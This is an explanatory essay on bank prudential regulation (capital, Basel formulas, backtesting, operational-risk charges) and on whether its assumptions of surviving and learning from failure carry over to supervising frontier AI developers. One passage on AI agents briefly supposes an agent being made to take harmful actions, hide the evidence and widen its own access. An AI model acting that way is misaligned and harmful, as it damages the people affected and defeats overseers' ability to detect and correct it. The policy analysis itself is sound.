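# Bank regulation's assumption that the system survives and learns from failure, and what it means for AI

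## How banks are regulated and what that regulation takes for granted

Prudential regulation is the rules and oversight that governments use to keep banks and other financial firms solvent and the financial system working. Much of it followed crises, above all the Great Depression of the 1930s and the global financial crisis of 2007–09. It assumes that the financial system will still exist after a failure, with people able to pay for the damage and repair it, and that they will learn something from the failure. Bankers and regulators seldom need to spell out these assumptions. They now matter outside banking because several authors want governments to oversee the most advanced AI companies in a similar way, and some researchers think, though others dispute it, that an AI failure could be impossible to recover from.

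### What a bank does and how it fails

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years, which economists call maturity transformation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), written when Ben Bernanke, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig won the economics prize, explains why this is useful. Someone who borrows to buy a house needs to know that the lender will not suddenly demand the money back, while a saver wants at least some cash available for surprises. In Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model, households cannot predict when they will need their money, but they do not all need it at the same time, so a bank can pay the few who withdraw on a given day and keep the rest invested. Without banks, households would have to invest their savings directly in long projects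 and end them early, at a poor return, whenever they needed cash.

Banks fail in two main ways, and the first is through losses on their loans and other assets. Some borrowers never repay. Across a large number of loans those losses are usually small and predictable, but banks have little capital to absorb them. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and takes losses before depositors and other creditors do. *Bank failures* (Woods, 2023), a speech by the head of Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, put the banking system's assets at about twenty times its capital. So for every £100 of loans and other assets, roughly £5 of the funding belongs to the owners and £95 is owed to depositors and other creditors. A 5% fall in the value of the assets wipes out the owners' stake, and any further loss reduces what the bank has available to repay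 its creditors.

The second way a bank can fail is through a run, which can bring down a bank that was sound the day before. If a rumour starts that many depositors are about to withdraw, each depositor has a reason to withdraw first, even if the rumour is false, because the bank does not hold enough cash for everyone. To pay them, the bank has to call in loans early or sell assets quickly at whatever price it can get, and the losses on those sales may cause it to fail. Woods cites an estimate that liquidating a firm this way can destroy around a fifth of its value.

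One failure can then lead to others, because depositors at neighbouring banks get nervous and withdraw their money too. Surviving banks keep their money in assets they can sell quickly and stop making new loans, which makes it hard for businesses and households to borrow. The number of banks in the United States halved in three years after 1930. Between January 1930 and March 1933, industrial production fell by 46% and unemployment rose to 25%. Bernanke's research, also from 1983, found that factors tied directly to the failing banks accounted for most of the fall in output, whereas economists had mostly seen the failures as a result of the slump. Part of the reason is that a bank's knowledge of its borrowers is lost when it closes, and other lenders need years to rebuild it.

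### The tools, in the order in which they act

Regulators do not try to prevent every one of these failures. The Bank of England (2016) said it would not be its regulatory arm's job to ensure that no firm fails. Woods explains that preventing all bank failures would require either banning nearly all risk-taking by banks or using public money to rescue every bank that got into trouble. He does, however, claim "zero appetite for systemic financial crises". Individual banks may fail if they do so rarely, without taking others down, and in a way the authorities can manage.

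The earliest tool is supervision, the ongoing oversight of a firm by officials who can demand information and have discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors read internal documents and risk assessments, interview staff at every level, look at new products before launch, and require changes when they see something worrying (Wills, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*). They also run stress tests, which use a bank's books to check whether it would survive a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession. In a reverse stress test, the analyst assumes that the firm has failed and works back to the events that could have caused it, which helps when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*).

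Capital absorbs a bank's losses. Woods calls the increase in bank capital since 2008, which has roughly tripled it, by far the most important of the post-crisis reforms. Deposit insurance discourages runs by guaranteeing each depositor's money up to a limit (£85,000 in Britain when Woods spoke), so a depositor who trusts the guarantee has no reason to rush to withdraw. The central bank can also lend to a bank that is short of cash.

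If the bank fails anyway, the authorities take it over and wind it up, sell it or restructure it while keeping essential services running, a process called resolution. One method is to write down the bank's long-term debt so that its investors rather than taxpayers bear the losses. Large banks prepare for resolution with a living will, a plan for winding them up without a public rescue. A failure is followed by inquiries and, usually, new rules.

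Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms, went through nearly the whole sequence in 2023. It had invested heavily in long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its official capital ratio still looked strong because the rules it followed did not count the losses until it sold the bonds. Then withdrawals forced it to sell, the losses became public, and an attempt to raise fresh capital failed. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of all deposits, according to *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026). Deposit insurance did little to stop them because about 90% of the deposits were uninsured. The US authorities then guaranteed all deposits at the bank and opened a new lending facility to protect similar banks. In Britain, the Bank of England arranged the sale of the local subsidiary to HSBC in time for its business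 customers to make payroll on Monday morning. Later that spring, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank.

### Two assumptions and two kinds of loss

The survival assumption is that a system will still exist after a failure, with people and institutions able to pay, repair and investigate. The events of 2023 show it clearly. Woods counts that year as a success, which is hard to dispute given his aims, because two large banks failed and no systemic crisis followed. But the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's British customers needed a healthy HSBC. The other large failure, Credit Suisse, needed a healthy UBS to take it over, a Swiss central bank able to lend 168 billion francs, and a Swiss government whose guarantee people believed. Credit Suisse itself did not survive, but the survival assumption concerns the wider system, which closes a failed bank and carries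 on.

The learning assumption is that failures produce data and lessons that make later failures rarer or milder. Woods relies on it openly. Much of his speech lists fixes prompted by the two collapses, including a better way to ensure that depositors at small banks keep access to their money. He warns that regulators who do not "learn as we go along" will handle the next crisis worse.

A system can survive a failure without learning from it. Argentina has survived four banking crises since 1980, which raises the question of how much it learned from each. If the lessons have to come from the failure itself, a system must survive the failure to learn them.

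People often use "irreversible" for two kinds of very bad outcome that should be kept separate. An irreversible loss can't be undone, but the wider system may survive and learn from it. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a stolen dataset, which no payment can bring back once the records are out. The company can still compensate the people affected, a court can fine it, and other companies can fix the same security flaw. After a terminal failure, either no one survives or the survivors are unable to recover or correct course. Human extinction, whatever its cause, is the clearest example, because it would leave nobody to compensate and nobody to hold an inquiry. Banking history includes many irreversible losses, such as the years a family spent without the home it lost in 1932, but no terminal failures.

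### The record since 1970

Laeven and Valencia's database of banking crises is the best evidence for the survival assumption in banking. They count a crisis as systemic when a country's banking system shows serious distress, such as runs, heavy losses or closures, and the government intervenes on a large scale. "Large scale" normally means at least three of six measures, which include nationalising important banks, freezing deposits, and spending at least 3% of GDP on restructuring. Very severe losses qualify by themselves. They find 164 such crises between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. Most countries have had at least one.

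The typical crisis is expensive. These are the medians that Laeven and Valencia report:

| Median outcome | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost to the government, % of GDP | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Output lost over four years, % of one year's GDP | 31.75 | 10.8 |
| Peak share of bad loans, % of all loans | 11 | 30 |

The output figure is the total gap, over four years, between actual GDP and the path it was on before the crisis. The median of 31.75% means that the typical crisis in a rich country came with a loss of about a third of one year's production. Laeven and Valencia caution that the banking crisis did not cause all of this loss, since other shocks often hit the same economy at the same time.

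The worst cases are far above the medians. Indonesia spent 56.8% of GDP on its banks after 1997. Ireland lost more than a full year's output after 2008. In Lebanon, where the crisis began in 2019 and the authorities froze deposits, estimated losses in the financial system came to more than three times the country's annual GDP. Yet Indonesia, Ireland and Lebanon all still exist, with banks, governments and people who can argue about what went wrong. About two-thirds of the crises in the database ended in less than five years. (Laeven and Valencia stop the clock at five years, so their figures do not reveal how long the remaining third dragged on.)

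Governments have often covered bank losses that shareholders, creditors and insurance funds could not, because a state can still tax and borrow. Laeven and Valencia suggest that where a government lacks that capacity, the authorities may rely longer on central-bank loans to support banks instead of restoring their capital.

For banking, this record largely supports the survival assumption. A list of past crises can only contain survivable ones, because nobody compiles a database after a terminal failure, but this matters less in banking because there is an independent reason to expect survival. A banking crisis destroys financial claims and credit relationships, but it leaves the houses, the factories and nearly all of the people where they were, and other countries are usually still able to help. Even in 2008, when the crisis hit many rich countries at once, their central banks could still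 lend to one another. This reasoning does not automatically carry over to a different technology, so the 164 survived banking crises cannot simply be counted as evidence that its failures would be survivable too.

The record less firmly supports the assumption that the system learns from failure. The pandemic and the inflation that followed did not set off the wave of bank failures that many people feared. Laeven and Valencia credit both the enormous government support of those years and the reforms made after 2008, but the effects of the two are hard to separate.

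### Why the question arises for AI

Since 2025 several authors have proposed that governments oversee frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, much as they oversee banks. Wills argues for supervisors with access to the companies and power over them. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes safety buffers modelled on Basel III, the international standard for bank capital. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has cited bank examiners as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). In April 2026 a contributor to Lawfare proposed a similar idea, modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers. Banking is a natural model because its regulators have spent decades overseeing complicated private firms whose mistakes harm everyone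 else, but they learned how to do it from failures. Mehta writes that the reforms after 2008 dealt with the gaps in earlier bank regulation. Even if that is entirely right, those reforms followed a crisis that the banking system survived. AI regulators would have the same chance to learn only if people survive AI's worst failure.

It would be too quick to accept or reject bank regulation as a whole on these grounds, because its tools depend on the two assumptions to very different degrees. Three questions help to tell them apart:

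1. Does the tool act before the harm is done?
2. Does it need past failures to calibrate it?
3. Does it need someone left afterwards to pay, repair or learn?

Measures that prevent failures can still depend on past failures or on a system that survives. A supervisor who blocks a dangerous product acts early and does not depend on anyone surviving a failure, but may recognise the danger only because a similar product caused another bank to fail. Deposit insurance can stop a run before it starts, but only because depositors believe that somebody will be there to pay them.

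## Bank capital: a reserve that absorbs losses

Capital absorbs a loss without a decision by the bank or its regulator. For example, a bank might lend £1,000 million to companies, using £926 million of deposits and £74 million of its owners' money. The table shows its balance sheet before any losses and after borrowers fail to repay £50 million or £100 million.

| £ million | Before | After a loss of 50 | After a loss of 100 |
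|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1,000 | 950 | 900 |
| Debt to depositors | 926 | 926 | 926 |
| Capital | 74 | 24 | −26 |

The smaller loss wipes out about two-thirds of the owners' stake, and depositors lose nothing. The larger one wipes out the whole stake and leaves a £26 million shortfall that depositors, an insurance fund or taxpayers have to cover.

Calling capital a "reserve" is slightly misleading, because the bank has lent it out along with the deposits rather than keeping it in a vault. Capital also doesn't undo a loss. If a borrower spent £10 million on a factory that nobody needed, the steel and labour are gone whoever pays for them, and capital only means that the bank's owners pay first.

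Even after the smaller loss, the bank has too little capital left to absorb another loss of the same size. It has to rebuild by keeping its profits, selling new shares or lending less, all of which take time and require customers and investors who are still in business. So even when capital works perfectly, it relies on the survival assumption, because somebody has to replenish it after a bad year.

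### Calculating the requirement

The international rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies. Its 2004 agreement, Basel II, let banks use their own estimates of how risky their loans are if their supervisors approved. This is called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the reasoning and the mathematics.

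The calculation starts with expected loss, the average loss over a period:

Expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, which banks estimate from past defaults. LGD, loss given default, is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover after a default. EAD, exposure at default, is the amount the borrower owes when it defaults. For a £1 million company loan with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, the expected loss is £4,500 a year. Banks treat this as an ordinary cost of lending and cover it with the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside.

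Capital is for unexpected loss, the amount by which a very bad outcome exceeds that average. If companies defaulted independently of one another, a bank with thousands of small loans would lose close to the average every year and would need very little capital. But a recession hits many companies at once. The Committee represents this with a model in which a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. Part of the change in that value comes from the state of the economy, which affects every borrower, and part comes from the company's own luck. The Committee then picks a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, and works out what share of borrowers would default in it. The capital requirement, K, as a share of the exposure, is:

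K = LGD × N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ] − LGD × PD

- N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, comes out below x.
- G is the reverse of N, so G(p) is the value that such a draw falls below with probability p.
- R is the correlation, which measures how strongly a borrower's fortunes depend on the overall economy.
- 0.999 is the confidence level, the 99.9% standard.
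- PD and LGD have the same meanings as before, but LGD has to reflect a downturn, when collateral sells for less.

For the £1 million loan, G(0.01) is −2.33, so the company defaults if its assets do worse than 2.33 standard deviations below average. G(0.999) is 3.09, the size of the economic shock in the bad year. R is about 0.19. The expression in square brackets is (−2.33 + 0.44 × 3.09) / 0.90, or about −1.08. N(−1.08) is 14%, so 14% of such companies default in the bad year, compared with 1% in an ordinary year. The bank loses 45% of what the defaulting companies owe, or 6.3% of its lending. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.45% leaves capital of about 5.9%.

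The final step adjusts for the length of the loan, since a longer loan gives the borrower more time to deteriorate. The bank multiplies K by (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where M is the maturity in years and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)². Here b is about 0.137. The multiplier is exactly 1 for a one-year loan. For the standard 2.5-year loan it is 1.26, which raises the requirement to 7.4%, and for a five-year loan the requirement is 9.9%. *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) lists a "risk weight" of 92.32% for the 2.5-year loan, and multiplying that by the minimum capital ratio of 8% gives 7.39%, which matches the formula's result. The 7.4% requirement is why the bank at the start of this section had £74 million of capital for £1,000 million of loans.

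The same table shows how the requirement changes with the riskiness of the borrower, again for 2.5-year company loans with an LGD of 45%:

| Probability of default | Expected loss | Capital | Capital as a multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.045% | 2.4% | 53 |
| 1% | 0.45% | 7.4% | 16 |
| 5% | 2.25% | 12.0% | 5 |
| 20% | 9% | 19.1% | 2 |

Required capital is only about twice the average annual loss on loans to the riskiest borrowers, but more than fifty times the average annual loss on loans to the safest. The requirement depends more on theory when failures are rarer, and for the safest borrowers nearly all of it depends on the model's estimate of losses in a year that the bank has probably never been through.

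The result depends heavily on the correlation, R, which is hard to measure. The Committee sets R for large companies between 12% and 24% according to PD, using default records from the supervisors of the G10 group of rich countries. The safest companies get the highest values because they rarely fail except in a general slump, while weaker companies can fail for reasons of their own. For the example loan, the default rate in the bad year would be 9% if R were 12%, and nearly 18% if R were 24%. Under the later revisions in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, banks multiply R by 1.25 for loans to large financial institutions, which raises it to almost exactly 24% for a borrower with a 1% PD.

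The formula also gives a loan the same capital requirement whichever bank holds it. The Committee wanted this so that many countries and banks could use the formula, but the formula is accurate only for a bank with many small loans, where the risks specific to each borrower average out. Supervisors have to deal separately with a bank that lends heavily to a few borrowers.

Some of the inputs have changed since 2005. In the version of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* that takes effect in November 2028, the standard LGD for an unsecured loan to an ordinary company is 40%, which would lower the example from 7.4% to about 6.6%. In March 2026, US bank regulators proposed replacing internal models with standardised methods for setting the capital requirements of banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick InfoBytes (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) invited comments until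 18 June. These banks would no longer influence the estimates, but their required capital would still depend on the riskiness of their assets.

### What the 99.9% standard accepts

At a 99.9% confidence level, the Basel Committee expects a bank's losses to exceed its capital "on average once in a thousand years". In a country with 4,000 banks, that would happen to an average of four banks a year. The Committee chose this level deliberately. It considers it wasteful to hold capital against the worst case, in which a bank loses its entire loan book in one year, because that is so unlikely and the money could go to profitable investments instead.

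More safety requires more capital. Before the maturity adjustment, a standard of one failure in ten thousand years would raise the requirement for the example loan from 5.9% to about 9.5%. Ruling out failure altogether would take about 44.6%, the most the bank could lose on the loan beyond the expected loss, so regulators who set a lower requirement are planning for some failures.

The average is four failures a year, but the failures would be concentrated in some years because all borrowers in the Committee's model depend on the same economy. If all 4,000 banks had well-diversified loans and exactly the required capital, none would fail in 999 years out of a thousand, and all would fail in the remaining one. Real banks differ from one another, so their failures would be less concentrated than that, but still not evenly spread. The standard applies to each bank separately and does nothing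 to stop them from failing together.

The standard is also less strict than it sounds. The Committee set it high partly to offset errors in banks' estimates, and partly because some of the capital it counted, known as tier 2, absorbs losses less well than the owners' money. The size of the loss in the thousandth year also doesn't affect the calculation, so a shortfall of £1 million counts the same as one of £500 million.

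Regulators can accept all this because other institutions deal with the banks that fail. The same odds are much harder to accept for a failure that could happen only once, to everyone. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a century, and with only one world, we can't rely on most of a population surviving.

### Does more capital prevent crises?

The formula is about individual banks and a hypothetical bad year. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) examines what capital has done for whole banking systems, using the balance sheets of banks in 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2015. It measures capital as a share of total assets, without the Basel risk weights. That share fell from around 30% in the late nineteenth century to between 5% and 10% after the Second World War, and has stayed in that range since. It did not drop in the decades before 2008, contrary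 to a common belief.

In their first test, a country's capital ratio did not help to predict a systemic banking crisis in the following year, after allowing for lending growth over the previous five years and lasting differences between countries. Over the full period, two extra percentage points of capital went with a slightly higher chance of a crisis (0.34 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 5% a year). After 1945 there was no clear relationship.

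Other measures did much better. A forecast can be scored by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen crisis year as riskier than a randomly chosen normal year, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For the years after 1945, a forecast based on lending growth scored 0.74. Adding the capital ratio left the score at 0.74, while adding the share of banks' debt from sources other than deposits, such as bonds and loans from other banks, raised it to 0.84.

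Capital reduced the damage after a crisis had begun. Jordà and colleagues compared recessions that came with a banking crisis to ordinary recessions. Where banks had entered the recession with below-average capital, output per person five years later was about 9% lower than after an ordinary recession, compared with about 3% lower where banks had above-average capital. Lending also recovered faster in the better-capitalised systems. The difference took about three years to appear, and it remained when they excluded the 2007–08 crisis.

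The finding on prevention may understate capital's protective effect, because banks that take more risk may hold more capital at the insistence of investors or regulators. The researchers tried to address this by controlling for house prices, economic volatility and the returns that investors earned on bank shares. They also tried to isolate changes in capital that came from past profits. This made the relationship between capital and crises slightly negative, as a protective effect would, but too weak to distinguish from zero. The study also uses a simple capital ratio without risk weights, so a bank full of government bonds can have the same ratio as a bank full of property loans. The study therefore supports the claim that capital is a poor warning sign more strongly than the claim that raising it has no effect on the number of crises.

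This evidence is consistent with Woods's praise for the capital increases since 2008. But the best-supported benefit of capital is a faster recovery, which helps only if the system survives.

### Capital as a stake in the outcome

On a contrary view, enough capital prevents failures by changing how bankers behave. Suppose a bank can take a gamble that is equally likely to gain or lose £10. If its owners have only £2 invested in the bank, they gain £10 when the gamble succeeds and lose £2 when it fails, because creditors or the deposit insurer bear the other £8. The gamble attracts them even though it is worth nothing on average. If the owners have £20 invested, they bear the whole loss and no longer have this reason to gamble.

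Several of the studies that Jordà and colleagues review support this. Esty's work on American savings and loan associations and Gan's on the Texas property crash of the 1980s fit the idea that badly capitalised lenders gamble. Berger and Bouwman found that capital protects individual banks, especially small ones, against default. Behn and colleagues found that crises were more likely where capital was low. But Gropp and colleagues found little evidence that badly capitalised banks gamble, and Jiménez and colleagues found that Spanish banks with higher required buffers took more risk during the boom of the early 2000s.

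Some of these findings are compatible, since capital may save a single bank from its own bad loans but do little when a whole country's banks have made the same mistake. A supporter of much higher requirements could add that no rich country since 1945 has tried capital ratios anywhere near 20% or 30%. Banks in the late nineteenth century had ratios that high and crises still happened, but many of the countries they operated in had little or no bank regulation.

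The deeper disagreement is about why banks get into trouble. If bankers knowingly gamble with other people's money, making them put in more of their own should help. If they sincerely believe their loans are safe, a larger stake changes little, because they don't expect to lose it. Jordà and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Bank shares tended to do well in the years before a crisis, even where capital was high, and then fell sharply, so shareholders whose own money was at risk did not see the danger either. Having money at stake makes people more careful only about risks they can see. This matters for AI too, since a developer may be sincerely wrong about whether a system is safe.

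### Is there an equivalent of capital for AI?

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity in August 2026, tried to apply bank methods to AI agents. These are AI systems that act as well as give answers, for example by moving money, editing records or running code, often without a person checking each step. The formula for expected loss has a natural counterpart:

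Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Blast radius is how much the agent can reach, such as how many accounts or records. Severity depends partly on the chance that somebody notices the action in time and can reverse it. A bank can usually estimate its three factors separately and multiply them. Nagaraj and Lee warn against doing this for AI agents, because a single attacker can raise all three at once by making the agent misbehave, hiding the evidence and widening its access. In their simulation, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages, and the one-in-a-thousand outcome was 210 times the expected harm. They chose the simulation's numbers for illustration, so these results show only how far such a calculation could go wrong.

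Like a bank, an AI company could in principle estimate both expected and unexpected harm. Nagaraj and Lee argue that it would then have nothing equivalent to capital to hold against the unexpected part. They say capital works because financial losses share a common unit, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever it arises, and later income can replace lost money. They argue that harm caused by AI agents has none of these properties.

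To illustrate the problem of finding a common unit, they describe a single session in which an agent leaks passwords, sends money to the wrong account and breaks a compliance rule. They see no defensible exchange rate between these harms, and think that choosing one would hide a value judgement inside a number. But courts choose such rates whenever they award damages for an injury or a breach of privacy, and banks already hold capital against operational risk, which includes fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems. A value judgement is unavoidable, but a court or a legislature can make it openly. A more practical difficulty is that a company may have to pay much less than its victims lose, so capital based on expected fines could keep the company solvent without being enough to compensate them.

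The argument about interchangeability compares capital with containment, meaning safeguards such as human review, limits on an agent's permissions, the ability to reverse its actions and a switch to turn it off. Nagaraj and Lee are right that a company can't use spare reviewers to reverse a payment, and that each safeguard catches only some harmful actions. Anyone who proposes "safety buffers" for AI therefore has to explain what the buffer would consist of. But banks also have safeguards that can't replace one another, since a credit check doesn't stop a cyberattack, and they hold capital as well. Containment is a poor substitute for capital, but an AI company could have both, and its money would be as interchangeable as a bank's in paying for harm that money can compensate.

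Reversibility is the most important of the three. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against an irreversible loss, such as the stolen dataset, because no reserve can undo it, and they prove a version of this mathematically within their model. But their condition is too strict to describe capital, because bank capital does not reverse losses either. It cannot recover the steel used in the useless factory. Capital ensures that the owners bear the loss and that the bank can still pay everyone else, and it could do the same for many of an AI company's irreversible losses. For example, damages for a death do not bring the person back, but the money still helps the family to live.

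Whether this is enough depends on the purpose of the rule. A financial reserve can help ensure that victims are compensated. But a reserve of any size does nothing directly to keep the harm itself below a limit, so Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion holds for rules with that aim. After a terminal failure, a reserve could not pay compensation either.

The remaining effect of capital is on conduct beforehand, which it can influence even if the reserve never pays out. A company worth £10 billion that could cause £100 billion of damage puts only £10 billion of its owners' money at risk, much like the bank owners with £2 at stake. Requiring it to hold more capital would give its owners more to lose and so a stronger reason to be careful. But the requirement would not give them more to lose in a terminal failure, because they would lose everything they have, probably including their lives, with or without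 it.

Capital could still reduce the risk of a terminal failure indirectly, but only if that failure shares causes, such as carelessness, with smaller and more frequent accidents. A company that has to pay for those accidents has a reason to fix what caused them, though its managers must also recognise the danger in time.

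## Estimating risk from past losses

The probabilities of default in the capital formula come from counting how many similar borrowers failed to repay in the past. Basel II requires at least five years of such records, as Pluto and Tasche note in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (2005). If 100 of a bank's 10,000 borrowers default each year, the bank has about 500 defaults to study after five years, and it may have been profitable throughout. Even when a loss destroys a bank, others survive to study it. Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid enormous losses, and supervisors and rival banks could read how he had done it.

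Regulators also use past losses to check banks' trading models and, in some countries, to set the capital that banks hold against operational risk. All of this evidence comes from losses that somebody survived.

### Testing a trading model against results

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies estimate every day how much they could lose by the next day. The usual measure is value-at-risk. At the 99% level, the bank expects to lose more than this amount on only one trading day in a hundred. Backtesting means comparing these estimates with what happened. *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, part of the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook, describes the standard procedure, which is to count how many times in the previous 250 business days the bank lost more in a day than it had estimated. These days are called "exceptions", and an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions over that period.

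The Basel Committee sorts the results into zones. Its current rules, on the website of its host, the BIS (Bank for International Settlements), set these multipliers for the capital figure that comes out of the bank's model:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

So a bank in the red zone has to multiply its figure by a third more than a bank in the green zone.

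The zones allow for luck, since an accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year, but only about one chance in 4,000 of producing ten or more. In the amber zone the model could be either good or bad, and the Saudi central bank's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones* encourages the bank to supply more information about its model before anyone acts. A bad model can also be lucky: if losses exceed its estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, it still has a 44% chance of ending the year in the green zone.

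Backtesting is one of the better checks in bank regulation, because the bank makes a new forecast every day and usually survives the exceptions, the days when its losses exceed the forecast. Supervisors can't use it on the 99.9% standard for loans, because they would have to wait about 2,500 years for the two or three exceptions that a trading model produces in a single year.

### A lower charge for a clean record

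The BIS defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It covers embezzlement, hacking and errors in computer models, so the capital requirement for operational risk is the one that most resembles a charge for harm caused by AI systems. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* calculates this requirement from the size of the business and its past losses.

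The size part is the business indicator component, or BIC. The bank adds up its income from interest, services and trading under detailed accounting rules to get its business indicator. The BIC is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion has a BIC of €1.47 billion.

The loss component, LC, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. The two together determine the internal loss multiplier, which AnalystPrep, a publisher of study notes for finance exams, gives as:

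Multiplier = ln( e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8 )

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. When LC equals BIC, the bracket comes to exactly e, whose logarithm is 1. The capital requirement is the BIC times the multiplier. For the bank with a BIC of €1.47 billion, the results are:

| Average annual losses | LC / BIC | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | €0.80 billion |
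| €98 million | 1 | 1.00 | €1.47 billion |
| €196 million | 2 | 1.24 | €1.82 billion |
| €980 million | 10 | 2.08 | €3.06 billion |

Suppose this bank records no losses for ten years and then loses €1 billion to a fraud. Its requirement rises from €0.80 billion to €1.48 billion, although the weakness that made the fraud possible was probably there all along. If the bank records no other losses, the requirement falls back to €0.80 billion once the fraud is more than ten years old.

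A firm whose only serious loss would be terminal would stay in the top row of the table for as long as it existed. Its multiplier would still be 0.54, the lowest the formula can produce, on the day before that loss, and nobody would be left to recalculate it afterwards. A real AI company would also have smaller losses, and only those would raise its multiplier.

A bank with less than five years of reliable loss records normally has to hold the full BIC, as if its multiplier were 1, so missing data does not reduce the capital it must hold. Once it has enough records, a history of low losses counts in its favour. But the records leave out some alarming events, because banks subtract any money they recover before entering a loss, and can ignore events with a net loss below €20,000. A bank that sends €500 million to the wrong account and gets all of it back therefore has nothing to enter, even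 if the mistake nearly ruined it.

### Regulators who ignore the loss record

The Basel Committee lets national supervisors set the multiplier at 1 for every bank, so that only the size of the business matters. Countries have split on whether to do this, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association that collects operational-loss data from banks. Australia and the European Union have left out loss history, and the UK will do the same when its rules take effect in January 2027. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore use it, and India has decided to use it but had set no start date. South Africa's new framework also uses it, according to BLSA's *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025). In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision suggested leaving loss history out of the American rules.

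The British regulator's reasons, as summarised by ORX, come close to a general case against estimating rare disasters from past losses. Operational losses are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few enormous losses make up much of the total, and there are few of them to study. They also differ so much that one rarely helps to predict the next. A rogue trader's losses in 2015 are little help in predicting those from a software failure in 2026. Old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes, yet the formula gives a loss from nine years ago the same weight as one from last year. The regulator also objected that capital rises too slowly as losses grow; in the table above, ten times the losses only doubles the requirement.

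Setting the multiplier at 1 removes the reward for a clean record, which is an improvement if such a record is weak evidence of safety. But two firms of the same size still face the same charge, even if only one of them could cause a catastrophe. The British regulator has therefore replaced part of the formula with supervisors' judgement, assessing each bank case by case to account for risks the formula misses.

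Basel II had let banks, with their supervisors' permission, build their own models of operational losses using a wide range of methods. These models had to estimate the loss in a one-in-a-thousand year, often from about a decade of records. Two curves can fit ten years of ordinary losses equally well and give very different estimates for such a year, because almost none of the data come from losses that extreme. In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed scrapping the models, and in December 2017 it settled on the replacement. Its stated aim, as ORX reports it, was to balance simplicity, comparability between banks and sensitivity to risk. Of these three, banks' own models achieved at most sensitivity to risk, and there was little way to check that for the rarest losses.

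### When there are no failures to count

Some kinds of borrower, such as governments and other banks, hardly ever default. If a bank had seen none of them default, counting past defaults would give an estimated probability of zero. Pluto and Tasche, who worked at Germany's central bank, instead asked how high the probability could be before a record with no defaults became implausible.

If each of n borrowers defaults independently with probability p, the chance that none of them defaults is (1 − p)^n. At a 95% confidence level, the upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

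Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Pluto and Tasche apply this to an imaginary portfolio with 100 borrowers in the best grade, 400 in the middle and 300 in the weakest, none of whom has defaulted. For the weakest grade they use only its own 300 borrowers. For the best grade they cautiously assume that its borrowers are no safer than the others, which lets them use all 800 and gives a bound of 0.37%.

The results for the weakest grade show how much depends on choices that the data can't settle:

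| Upper bound for 300 borrowers with no defaults | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, independent defaults | 0.23% | 0.99% | 2.28% |
| One year, correlated defaults | 0.37% | 2.78% | 9.84% |
| Five years, correlated defaults | 0.07% | 0.37% | 1.23% |

If defaults are correlated, a year without defaults may only mean that the economy did well, so it rules out fewer possible default rates. More years of data help a great deal. But the choice of confidence level alone can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more, and no statistical rule determines which level is right. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) reports that critics found the method too conservative and that banks apparently used it widely anyway. The paper proposes that, instead of choosing a confidence level, the bank start with a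 range of beliefs about the default rate and update them on the evidence. When correlation is low, the result is similar to a bound at 50% to 75% confidence.

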